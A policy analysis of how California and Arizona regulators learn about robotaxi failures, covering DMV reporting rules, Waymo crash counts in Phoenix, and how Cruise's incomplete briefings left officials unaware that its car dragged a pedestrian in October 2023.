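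The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The officer can mark the notice for priority review if the driving appeared to put others at risk, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Section 228.42, which sets these deadlines, does not specify when a company "receives" a notice left in an empty car. The sensible reading is that the company receives it when the officer leaves it there, at least if the officer tells the remote staff, but a company might argue that it receives the notice only when someone at the depot finds it.

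The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines apply only to police notices, as California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) confirms. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* incorrectly reported that companies must give the DMV details of "any incident" within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases. Companies still have five days to report a serious crash under federal rules, and they can leave a stalled car for the quarterly report. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, counts the 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice, but it lets the DMV choose another timeframe. The DMV chose to count from receipt of the notice.

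A third deadline applies to the police. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send it to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident. The Assembly's briefing says police need not give the DMV a copy, but that is true only of ordinary traffic stops. In those cases, the DMV depends on the company to forward evidence against itself. The briefing adds that police have no clear way to check that a notice arrived. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy in every case would be a simple fix.

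Once the DMV has the notice, it can ask for sensor data and for audio and video of the stop. It does not impose a fine. The statute also bars any presumption that the car is unsafe and lets the company dispute what happened. KTVU reported that repeated or severe violations may lead to restrictions or the loss of a permit, but the rules do not set a number of violations. A company can also lose its permit for failing to forward a notice on time.

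Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He saw some validity in the argument that keeping score is enough to motivate a company, but said the point is "what happens" as a result. This seems right. A hundred notices about the same kind of turn would be good evidence of a software fault, provided someone at the DMV sorts them by type and asks the company about the pattern.

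No count of the notices issued since July appears to be public. The nearest figure is for parking tickets. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines of $957,008, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). These tickets are for parking violations, so they don't show how often police have reported a robotaxi for its driving.

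### Questions from the DMV and orders from emergency crews

Without waiting for a police notice or a scheduled report, the DMV can send a preliminary information notice about any incident, including a traffic violation, a system failure or a car that left its approved conditions. It can base the notice on a credible report from the public or one posted on a "publicly accessible" platform, which would include a bystander's video on social media. The DMV can follow up with a request for information to get a fuller account.

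These notices can cover events that the routine reports miss. The DMV may ask for video, the software version, the causes and the company's remedy. It may also ask the company to identify "all incidents of the type described". That request is the most valuable one for a fleet with shared software, because an outsider who films one car driving into a closed lane cannot know how many others did the same.

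The company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a "reasonable time", which depends on the nature and scope of the problem. The DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating. A company that misses a deadline the DMV sets risks its permit.

The new rules also let the DMV suspend permits for a wider range of misleading statements. Previously, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* let the DMV suspend a permit after 30 days' notice if the application contained incorrect or misleading information. This now applies to any submission, including routine data and replies to the DMV's questions. The DMV could already suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresented safety information, so the change matters for misleading statements that do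 not obviously concern the safety of the technology.

The DMV can now also impose milder sanctions when an answer raises concerns. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, days after the CPUC let Cruise run commercial service around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Today it could order that reduction, or restrict a company's hours, area or road types. It barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

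Rules that also took effect on July 1 give police and fire crews separate channels for emergencies. Each company must keep a telephone line open whenever its cars are on public roads and answer within 30 seconds. During the December power cut, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. A firefighter beside a car must also be able to reach the company within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle. The staff who answer must know what is happening around the car and be able to immobilize it, move it as directed or let the crew move it.

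To clear robotaxis from an area, emergency officials send the company a geofencing message that identifies the place by street address, intersection or coordinates. The order lasts as long as the official specifies. The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave, but a car caught in traffic may take longer to get out. An agency that wants to use this system must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the details. A fire department that has not given notice could be unable to use the system in an emergency.

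These channels get information to the company quickly, but not necessarily to the state. The DMV doesn't require companies to regularly report emergency calls, how long they took to answer them, or which cars stayed inside a closed area. A company that took five minutes to answer a call would break the rule, but the DMV would get no routine record of it. The DMV could still find out if it asked or if the fire department complained.

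### Cost, duplication and the industry's other objections

Covington warns that the new reports overlap with NHTSA's order and with other state and local requirements. This objection is weak for crashes because California copied the federal order's reporting contents and deadlines. Companies must enter the information in the DMV's own template, which is inconvenient but hardly requires a second investigation. The reports on miles and immobilizations do add work, but they provide information that the federal order does not require.

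The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) had a better case against an early draft that gave companies 24 hours to answer a preliminary information notice. It argued that an answer could require dozens of staff around the world. Finding the cause of a software fault in a day is often impossible, and a hurried answer may be wrong. But a company can usually find the video of a known incident sooner than it can explain what happened. The final rule allows a "reasonable time" for both the footage and the explanation, and lets the DMV shorten that time case by case. It could instead have set a short deadline for existing footage and a longer one for the explanation.

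The association also objected to submitting safety cases. Other commenters considered the DMV's version broader than industry standards such as UL 4600 and worried that outside reviewers might leak secrets. The DMV rejected the complaint about breadth and promised confidentiality terms in the reviewers' contracts, Covington reports. Some commenters argued that the DMV's geofencing requirements went beyond the statute, according to the agency's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

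The application fee for deployment is only $3,275, so most of the cost comes from staff, testing and delay. Testing is a heavier burden for small companies. A change in operating hours may require 25,000 test miles, which a large test fleet could cover in days, but a newcomer with ten cars would have to drive each one 2,500 miles. If the rules discourage small competitors, the mileage requirement is a more likely reason than having to submit a quarterly spreadsheet.

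### What a company can still keep to itself

A robotaxi company does not have to report its own traffic violations, even though it may have the best record of them. If a car runs a red light on an empty street, the car's logs may clearly record it, but the company can fix the fault without telling anyone unless there was a crash, an officer saw it, or the DMV asks. The same applies to the car in the earlier example that drove between cones and stopped short of a trench.

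A malfunction can also go unreported if the car stops safely. In October 2021 a driverless Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. The cause was a rounding error that the software could mistake for a fault in the car's location. If a car with the same error rolled to a stop at the kerb instead, it would not count as immobilized, because it would not be in an active traffic lane. The DMV's new reports on system failures would not include it either, because they count takeovers by a person in the driver's seat. The error would still be in the software of the company's other cars.

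The routine reports also omit how often remote staff step in, the number that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey. The safety case describes how remote assistance should work and how long the connection takes, but the DMV's list does not include a running count of requests. If a software update doubled how often cars needed help, the company would see the increase that day, while the DMV might learn of it only after some of those cars had blocked a street.

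## Phoenix: learning of failures where the state asks for little

Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public in Arizona since 2020, longer than anywhere else. Arizona law does not require the routine reports that robotaxi companies now file with California's DMV, so the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) mostly has to learn of failures from police, federal data or the news.

### What a company has to file

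In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that told state agencies to support the testing of automated cars, with a licensed person monitoring each one. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, the state also formed a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee to advise ADOT and help advance the technology. Those two jobs can conflict when a car fails. There is little record of the committee: ADOT last updated its web page in 2016, according to azbikelaw, a blog on cycling and traffic law, and the timeline in ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* does not mention it.

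Ducey's second order, in March 2018, set terms for cars with nobody inside. A company had to state in writing that its cars met all applicable requirements, and a car had to stop or reach a safe state if its automated driving system failed. The state police issued a protocol for officers that May. In 2021, HB 2813 turned much of the order into law.

Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* now requires a company to have the written statement and a plan for dealing with police before it goes driverless. The plan must cover everything in the 2018 protocol, including collisions, traffic violations and crimes involving the car. If either document is missing, ADOT can order the company to stop at once. Neither document has to contain test results or a list of past incidents.

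Arizona requires even less for testing with a safety driver. The company fills in a form affirming that its cars follow the law, and ADOT promises to contact it within 24 to 48 hours. Tesla filed on September 19, 2025, and had approval within days, as ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* reported.

### How a crash reaches the state

HB 2813 gives a driverless car roughly the same duties after a crash as a human driver. The car must stop and stay at the scene until it or its owner has contacted police and the other party has the owner's name, address and registration number. If the car hits an unattended vehicle, the car's owner must find the other vehicle's owner or leave a note. If the car damages a sign or fence, the company must take reasonable steps to tell whoever owns it. The Arizona House of Representatives summary of these duties does not include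 a report to ADOT.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. Phoenix police gave the public account, and Waymo did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Waymo vehicle crashes 1 week after federal investigation launched into accidents* (Hahne, 2024). An ADOT official who missed the news could have looked for the crash in the state's database. According to azbikelaw, police must submit a report if a crash injures anyone or causes more than about $2,000 of damage, and most reports arrive within a couple of weeks. But the damage was minor, so this crash may have fallen below the threshold.

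Even a crash above the threshold is hard to identify in the database as a robotaxi crash. The "driverless" label also covers parked cars, and police entered some Waymo cars as having a driver. The database gives a car's make and body style but not its model or the officer's narrative. To find Waymo crashes, an official could search for white Jaguars and then request the full reports one at a time.

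Federal crash reports reach the public faster than records obtained by request, but NHTSA gives only the month of each crash and withholds its location. Waymo voluntarily publishes the full date, time and place of its crashes, so they can be matched to other records. Arizona could not count on another company to do the same.

Crashes that badly hurt people are reported quickly. On November 16, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that police were investigating a crash involving two Waymo cars near 20th Street and Van Buren. One person had life-threatening injuries and two others were hurt. Learning of smaller failures depends more on luck. ABC15 learned of one collision from the TikTok account of a truck driver who used a loading dock next to a Waymo depot. Stern, a reporter at Phoenix New Times, found another in police files that Chandler and Tempe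 released under the public records law. In that case, a driverless Waymo car caused a crash in October 2020 by stopping unexpectedly in the road after a technical malfunction.

ADOT's powers are narrow once it hears of a problem. The enforcement section in Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2022) is almost the only way the department can restrict a car for safety reasons. Before questioning a company, ADOT needs evidence indicating that the car is "likely not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people. That wording fits a worn brake better than a bad decision by software, since a car that turns into a closed road may have nothing mechanically wrong with it. ADOT could argue that the software is part of the car's condition, but the company could reasonably disagree.

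ADOT's own staff have noticed the lack of data. In the slides *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*, Amanda Abruzzo of its Motor Vehicle Division listed "possible codification of reporting requirements" and reporting by first responders among the state's next steps. Abruzzo also argued that cities and emergency crews should help collect the data.

### Five counts of Waymo's crashes

Journalists and a blogger have tried to assemble the record that the state does not keep. Their counts cover similar years but differ widely.

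| Record | Waymo crashes in Arizona | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reports, as counted by the broadcaster Arizona's Family | 202 | 2021–2024 |
| Waymo's published file | 188, including 61 marked as reported to police | September 2020–December 2024 |
| Police reports collected in a 2026 analysis | 88 | September 2020–December 2024 |
| Police reports collected by Arizona's Family in 2025 | 71 | Not stated |
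| Waymo's 61 police-reported crashes that azbikelaw found in ADOT's database | 28 | September 2020–December 2024 |

The last count is the most worrying for the state. Azbikelaw searched the database by hand for the 61 crashes that Waymo marked as police-reported, using the date, time and nearest cross streets. More than half did not turn up, including four in which Waymo's file listed an injury. Azbikelaw also found two crashes in the database that Waymo had marked as not reported to police, but did not check all 127 in that group.

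One person did this search and offers several innocent explanations. Police may have entered a wrong time or street, or decided later that the damage was too small to submit a report, though that would not explain the four injury crashes, because any injury makes a crash reportable. Cities may also have failed to send some reports. ADOT could find out far more easily than a blogger, since it can ask the cities.

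The gap between Waymo's 61 and the 88 in the 2026 analysis needs a different explanation. Some police reports involve cars with a safety driver, such as one rear-ended by an SUV in Tempe in 2023, while Waymo's safety comparisons cover only driverless trips. Waymo may also have mislabelled some crashes, as the two found by azbikelaw suggest. The totals alone do not show that Waymo left any crash out of its file.

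The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports an analysis of police records from Phoenix, Scottsdale, Chandler, Mesa and Tempe. In 43 of the 88 crashes (49%), the other driver fled and the Waymo car stayed. Per mile driven, that was 2.4 times the rate for human drivers in Maricopa County. The Phoenix Focal's articles are staff summaries, and they credit the underlying work only to "local investigators".

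Waymo praised the method but said nobody can tell whether its cars suffer more hit-and-runs or whether it calls the police more often than other people. More frequent reporting is plausible, because someone who finds a scraped bumper in a car park may never report it, whereas HB 2813 gives Waymo a legal reason to contact police. But Waymo did not say how many hit-and-runs it has recorded, which would help to test this explanation.

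Experts suggested that some drivers leave because they do not know how to exchange details with an empty car. In Chandler in 2022, a driver who had caused a minor crash walked up to the Waymo car with her licence and registration, found nobody to give them to and left. Waymo says people can scan a code on the driver's door or contact it through its app. Sudden braking by the robotaxi may also contribute to these crashes. If so, some of the 43 partly reflect Waymo's driving, and the best evidence is in footage from Waymo's cameras.

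### Police requests for video

Officers investigating these hit-and-runs often failed to get the footage. In a 2023 Chandler case, a passenger photographed the fleeing car's number plate. Police repeatedly asked Waymo for video but never received it, and they let the case go inactive, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). Tempe police asked twice about the SUV that rear-ended a Waymo car and suspended the case a month later. In Mesa in 2024, a Waymo representative cited privacy and described the other vehicle only as a silver Honda SUV.

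The same year, a truck hit an empty Waymo car in Phoenix and drove away. Waymo's roadside specialist told the officer that the cameras "capture a lot" but that he could not access them at the scene. The file ends with the officer's note that the footage would probably reveal more.

Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order for footage and challenges requests that are too broad or lack a valid legal basis. Camille Dredge, its senior director for ride-hail operations, gave privacy as the reason. The policy is sound when police want a passing robotaxi's video of somebody else's crime, because a fleet of camera cars could otherwise become a surveillance network. Waymo does hand over footage through legal channels. Phoenix New Times reported that Chandler police obtained some with a warrant in a separate hit-and-run, and Los Angeles police published a clip of a driver hitting a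 pedestrian, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*.

The privacy argument is weaker when someone else has damaged the Waymo car. The company could send a few seconds of exterior video, or just the number plate, without showing a passenger. If police need a warrant for the footage, they will often drop a case over a dented door. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who studies automated vehicles, suspects that companies want to hide "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. Josh Kolsrud, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, suspects that Waymo wants to limit its liability. Neither offered evidence.

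Withholding footage can also hurt Waymo. In an Arizona crash report, unit 1 is the driver the officer considers most at fault. Police listed Waymo as unit 1 in 5 of the 28 crashes that the blog azbikelaw found. In two of those, Waymo reported that another driver cut in abruptly just before the collision. Azbikelaw tends to believe Waymo, because the company has video from every angle, and guesses that the officers never saw it. That may be right, but the state's record still lists Waymo as most at fault, and a reader who wants to correct it has only Waymo's account to rely on.

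NHTSA is in a stronger position than a Chandler officer. In one investigation, it asked Waymo for all video of each relevant incident, including incidents Waymo considered not reportable under the federal order. For reportable crashes, it requested footage from 30 seconds before contact until the end of the event, including what the car did after the collision.

### The police tape on Glendale Avenue

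On the night of Friday, November 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a scene in Phoenix where police were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) reported it the following Monday. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) cited video and police statements indicating that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. An officer contacted Waymo's support staff, who guided the car out remotely.

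Waymo gave a less alarming account. It said the car had stopped while trying to turn right, and an officer then strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a police SUV. The tape came loose and fell in front of the car, which inched forward until the officer signalled it to stop. After the officer called support, the car backed up and left by another route.

The two accounts imply different faults. Driving through taut tape would suggest that the car failed to detect the barrier or to understand it. Creeping over fallen tape would suggest that it treated the road as open once the barrier dropped, a smaller error but still a bad one at a crash scene. The difference may also determine whether Waymo must report the incident to NHTSA. Tearing the tape would arguably count as a crash, like flattening a cone, whereas rolling over fallen tape without damaging it would not.

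The car's logs and cameras could probably settle the matter, but ADOT may lack the evidence it needs to request them. California's DMV could have requested them based on the video alone.

That same week, Phoenix riders lost their freeway trips because Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after a California regulator banned them in that state (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Arizona can therefore benefit from California's oversight when a fault affects the whole fleet, but not when a fault shows up only on Arizona's roads.

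### Low crash rates and the case for asking little

Supporters of Arizona's approach can point to results. The Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group, calls Ducey's model "innovative" and counts 13 companies with permission to test or operate in the state. Waymo has driven more than 90 million driverless miles in Phoenix and says its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries there than human drivers would have had. If that is even roughly right, more people would have been hurt if the state had delayed Waymo for years while it designed reporting forms.

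Independent evidence also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would normally report to police, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Phoenix, they had 76% fewer.

The Phoenix figure deserves less weight than the overall one. David Kidd, who worked on the study, told KJZZ (2026) that it used only 64 Waymo crash narratives across all the cities, too few to conclude that the cars drive better in Phoenix than in Austin or San Francisco. If 21 of the 64 came from Phoenix, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 63% to 85% for the reduction there, which includes the overall figure of 68%.

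A low rate is also only as reliable as the records behind it. IIHS took the robotaxi crashes from federal reports, which it had to clean first, as its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. Researchers removed hundreds of redundant records, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because, for example, the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. Finally, they judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to police.

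The gaps in ADOT's database do not undermine this result and may make it conservative. The study took human drivers' crashes from state police records, so any that Arizona failed to record would make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's figures depend on whether the company reported its own crashes fully, which it has strong legal reasons to do but Arizona does not check. Even a complete crash record would probably leave out the Glendale Avenue incident. The good crash figures are a reason to let Waymo keep driving, but they do not justify leaving ADOT to learn about the company's mistakes from television.

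### A bill for near misses and logs

Arizona Senate's *SB 1417* (2026), which State Senator Bolick introduced, would make Arizona stricter than California in some respects. It would require ADOT to approve where and under what conditions each company's cars drive. Companies would send ADOT and the state police a quarterly report with their driverless miles, collisions, near misses and software changes that affect how the cars detect things. Violations would cost up to $25,000 each per day. The bill would have taken effect after December 31, 2026, too late to apply to the police-tape incident even if it had passed.

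The bill defines a near miss partly by "post-encroachment time", the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of under two seconds counts, such as when a robotaxi crosses the middle of a junction 1.5 seconds after a cyclist has cleared it. Hard braking to avoid a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle also counts. This would give the state a warning before anyone is hurt, which a crash report cannot do. But two-second gaps are common on busy streets, so a company that works downtown could report far more near misses than one in the suburbs. The count would be most useful for spotting a change in one company's driving after a software update.

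SB 1417 would also require cars to record enough data to reconstruct the 30 seconds before and after a collision or near miss. California's mandatory recorder covers only the time before a collision. Arizona's agencies could request the logs, and the bill would let companies disclose them to police investigating a collision. Such disclosure might have helped in the stalled hit-and-run cases, although the bill does not specify whether "operational data" includes video.

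The drafting has some weak points. The 12-month storage period starts at a collision, so it is unclear how long a company would have to keep data on a near miss. One clause lets companies notify ADOT up to ten days after a significant software update, but another seems to require approval for the same kind of change, which could delay a safety fix. The near-miss definition would leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or rolls slowly over police tape.

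## The Cruise crash of October 2023: how regulators missed the dragging

Cruise contacted its regulators within hours of its worst crash, on October 2, 2023, and briefed most of them the next day. But DMV officials left their briefing unaware that the robotaxi had dragged a woman about 20 feet. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Most of the evidence comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. Cruise filed the report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The report is strongest on what Cruise's staff knew, because their messages are timestamped. The firm interviewed no regulators, so the report is weakest on what officials saw on their screens.

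### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both crossed the intersection. On the far side, a woman was walking across the road against the pedestrian signal. She had already passed through the robotaxi's lane and had paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking. The impact threw her onto the Nissan's hood and roof and then into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her less than a second after she landed, having slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. The Nissan's driver fled.

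The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive driver would then have stopped to find out what had happened. The robotaxi ran over her with its left front wheel, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and set off again with her underneath. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping, about nine seconds after it first hit her.

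Exponent traced this second movement mainly to the software misjudging the woman's position. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane, not by making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. It was allowed to keep looking for up to 100 feet, but the car stopped after 20 because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

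The car pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, which made the woman's situation worse. A regulator therefore needed to know both whether the robotaxi had caused the crash and whether it had behaved safely afterwards. The answer mostly favoured Cruise on the first question but not on the second. The rest of the fleet's software had the same flaw, and Cruise later recalled 950 systems because of it.

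### What Cruise knew before the briefings

Three minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the robotaxi, but ended before the robotaxi pulled over. The first news stories did not mention the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had left it out. Cruise's executives could see from the clip that the stories were wrong, and they made correcting them their main priority that night. "We are under siege is my opinion," Prashanthi Raman, the vice-president for global government affairs, wrote to a colleague. A virtual meeting at 12:15 a.m., with more than 140 people invited, was largely about how to rebut the coverage.

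Cruise already had access to evidence of the dragging. A contractor at the scene had taken more than 100 photos and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood leading to where the car had stopped. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual chat channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images went into a company database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 a.m. on, but its records do not show who looked at the photos.

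According to a colleague's notes, one member of Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise did not interview them until October 10 and 12. Quinn Emanuel learned of them after Cruise had announced mass layoffs and could not interview either of them. One declined and the other did not reply.

The best evidence was a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras, which Quinn Emanuel calls the "Full Video". It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified staff only after all the car's data had uploaded, more than four hours later.

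At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a channel with 77 employees that the car had moved, which Wood had worked out from the remote assistance data. According to Luu, a software blogger whose notes on the investigation reproduce many of the internal messages, Wood wrote that the car had stopped next to the Nissan and then driven another one or two car lengths. Wood replied "I believe so" when someone asked if the pedestrian was under the vehicle while it moved.

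More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m. where the dragging was discussed. During the meeting, the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that the car had moved one or two vehicle lengths, but did not mention the woman underneath. In reply, Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he said might be "quite powerful", according to Luu. At 6:28 a.m. a link to the full video appeared in the main chat channel.

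Senior leaders discussed the dragging again at 6:45 and decided not to change the company's public statement. One participant told the investigators that they feared losing credibility if they edited it. The communications staff kept showing reporters a 21-second clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and kept telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Several outlets published this false claim. Senior members of the communications team knew by then that the car had moved on. Cruise stopped making the claim only on October 13, after a company lawyer objected.

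Cruise's communications chief argued, correctly as a matter of law, that the company owed the press less than it owed its regulators. But the same executives were preparing the messages for both, and the briefings for officials started from the story they had been telling reporters all night.

### Five briefings in one day

Cruise spoke with officials five times on October 3. Wood presented the video, or tried to, every time except on the phone call with the CPUC. The table shows what each body received.

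| Body and time | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging | What Cruise sent later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | Full video twice, over a poor connection | Nothing | Nothing, and the office did not ask for more |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Parts of the full video, which kept freezing or going blank | Nothing | Full video at 1:40 p.m. the same day, then written reports on October 3, October 11 and November 3, of which only the last mentioned the dragging |
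| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | The full video over a poor connection, according to most Cruise staff present; footage that ended at the car's first stop, according to the DMV | Nothing | Full video on October 13 |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by phone | No video; Cruise says it offered one and the CPUC's analyst says it did not | Nothing | Full video on October 19, with a written answer that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging |
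| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, 3:30 p.m. | Full video several times, without interruption | Confirmed it when officials asked | Nothing further on record; police had received the 14-second clip on the night of the crash |

Cruise usually briefed regulators by playing a video of an incident and answering any questions. Staff called this letting the video "speak for itself". The approach saves time and can look more open than a company's own summary, but it works only if officials can see the video, notice the important part and ask about it.

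Cruise's preparation for the NHTSA meeting shows that its staff understood the importance of the car's movement after it first stopped. Notes from 9:05 a.m. record that Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, considered the movement the "biggest issue candidly" and thought Cruise would need to explain it. Wood had an answer ready in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved again. The team also decided to play the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". But nothing in their script would have told NHTSA about the dragging unless someone raised it.

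Replying to Cruise's first email that morning, an NHTSA official had asked how the car moved before and "following impact", and whether the car or its remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped under it. A full answer to the first question would have included the 20-foot drag. Cruise's staff did not give one, and the officials at the meeting do not seem to have pressed for one.

Wood was working from home, and the video kept cutting out. At least two participants recalled that on one showing, Wood paused it after the initial impact to take questions and never restarted it. An official then asked if remote staff could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, and Wood said yes. Someone said that nobody should move a car while a person is trapped under it, though recollections differ on whether Wood or an official said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, when emergency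 crews told Cruise to keep the car still, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian trapped under it. NHTSA's officials said the video was worth a thousand words and thanked Cruise for getting in touch so quickly.

A Cruise lawyer noticed the problem straight away and told a colleague that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". The lawyer expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file. NHTSA had sent an upload link just as the meeting ended, and Cruise sent the file less than three hours later.

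The DMV's meeting began half an hour after NHTSA's ended. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, was at Cruise's offices for a visit already arranged to discuss expanding the fleet. That morning, a Cruise senior vice-president had emailed him a summary of the crash that ended before the pull-over. When Cruise staff met to prepare for the DMV briefing, they did not discuss the pull-over, even though Fenrick and Wood were there and had discussed it two hours earlier. Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, sat with Gordon during the briefing and later told the investigators that he had not yet heard about the dragging.

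Some Cruise employees recalled Wood saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". DMV officials know that term, but they would not infer from it that a woman was under the wheels.

Minutes after the DMV meeting, according to Luu's notes, Fenrick wrote to Raman that the officials had seemed a little unrealistic about whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's behaviour. Fenrick's "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in" that the car had moved after rolling over the pedestrian. Another participant reportedly told colleagues that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". Around the same time, Cruise's engineers showed senior staff a chart of the car's movements that left no doubt about the dragging, but no one called NHTSA or the DMV back.

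The meeting with the city agencies that afternoon went differently because the connection worked. A fire official asked if the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise replayed the video up to six times. "This car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" one official asked. Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees there were watching the full video for the first time, and one described seeing the car move again as a "jolt of lightning". Raman had watched it that morning over the poor connection with the mayor's adviser, and noticed that the car moved again but not that it was dragging someone. If a Cruise vice-president missed the dragging, DMV officials could plausibly have missed it too.

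Cruise's engineers and safety staff also asked that day whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. The cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for another three weeks with the same collision software. A regulator might have agreed with Vogt, but the DMV could not consider the question on October 3 because it did not know about the dragging.

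### The written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA received Cruise's one-day report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after it received the full video. The form asked for the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In the crash narrative, Cruise wrote that the robotaxi braked aggressively and made contact with the pedestrian, then described the Nissan's departure and the arrival of the emergency services. Cruise did not mention in the narrative that the robotaxi had driven on.

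A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the draft. Several people then edited it, changing "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" and adding that she had passed "completely" through the robotaxi's lane before the Nissan hit her. Both changes concern how she came to be in front of the car. Nobody discussed adding that the car then dragged her, although Fenrick had called this movement the biggest issue that morning and was one of the two people who had to approve the text.

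Cruise filed the second report on October 11, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, and repeated the narrative from the first. The paralegal had asked colleagues if there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped". An employee who dealt with the police replied that there were none. The employee meant the woman's medical condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered everything, and Cruise's procedures did not require a lawyer to check. Cruise therefore told NHTSA in the report that there was no new information, five days after *Forbes* published an article that mentioned the dragging in its headline.

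Cruise's lawyers later drafted a defence arguing that the reports were meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that the agency already had the video. Quinn Emanuel rejected the argument because the form explicitly calls for post-crash details. The lawyers also wrote that the report followed Cruise's "usual practice", which may have been true. According to the NHTSA order, Cruise reviewed its older reports and found four others that needed more detail about the automated system's part in the crash. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

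The argument about the video is stronger when applied only to NHTSA. The agency noticed the dragging in the footage and told Cruise on October 13 that many people there were worried that the car had not stayed stopped. Three days later, it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behave around pedestrians. Cruise's staff were surprised. According to one employee, an NHTSA official had said on October 12 that the company was "quite upfront" and had told the agency everything it needed to know.

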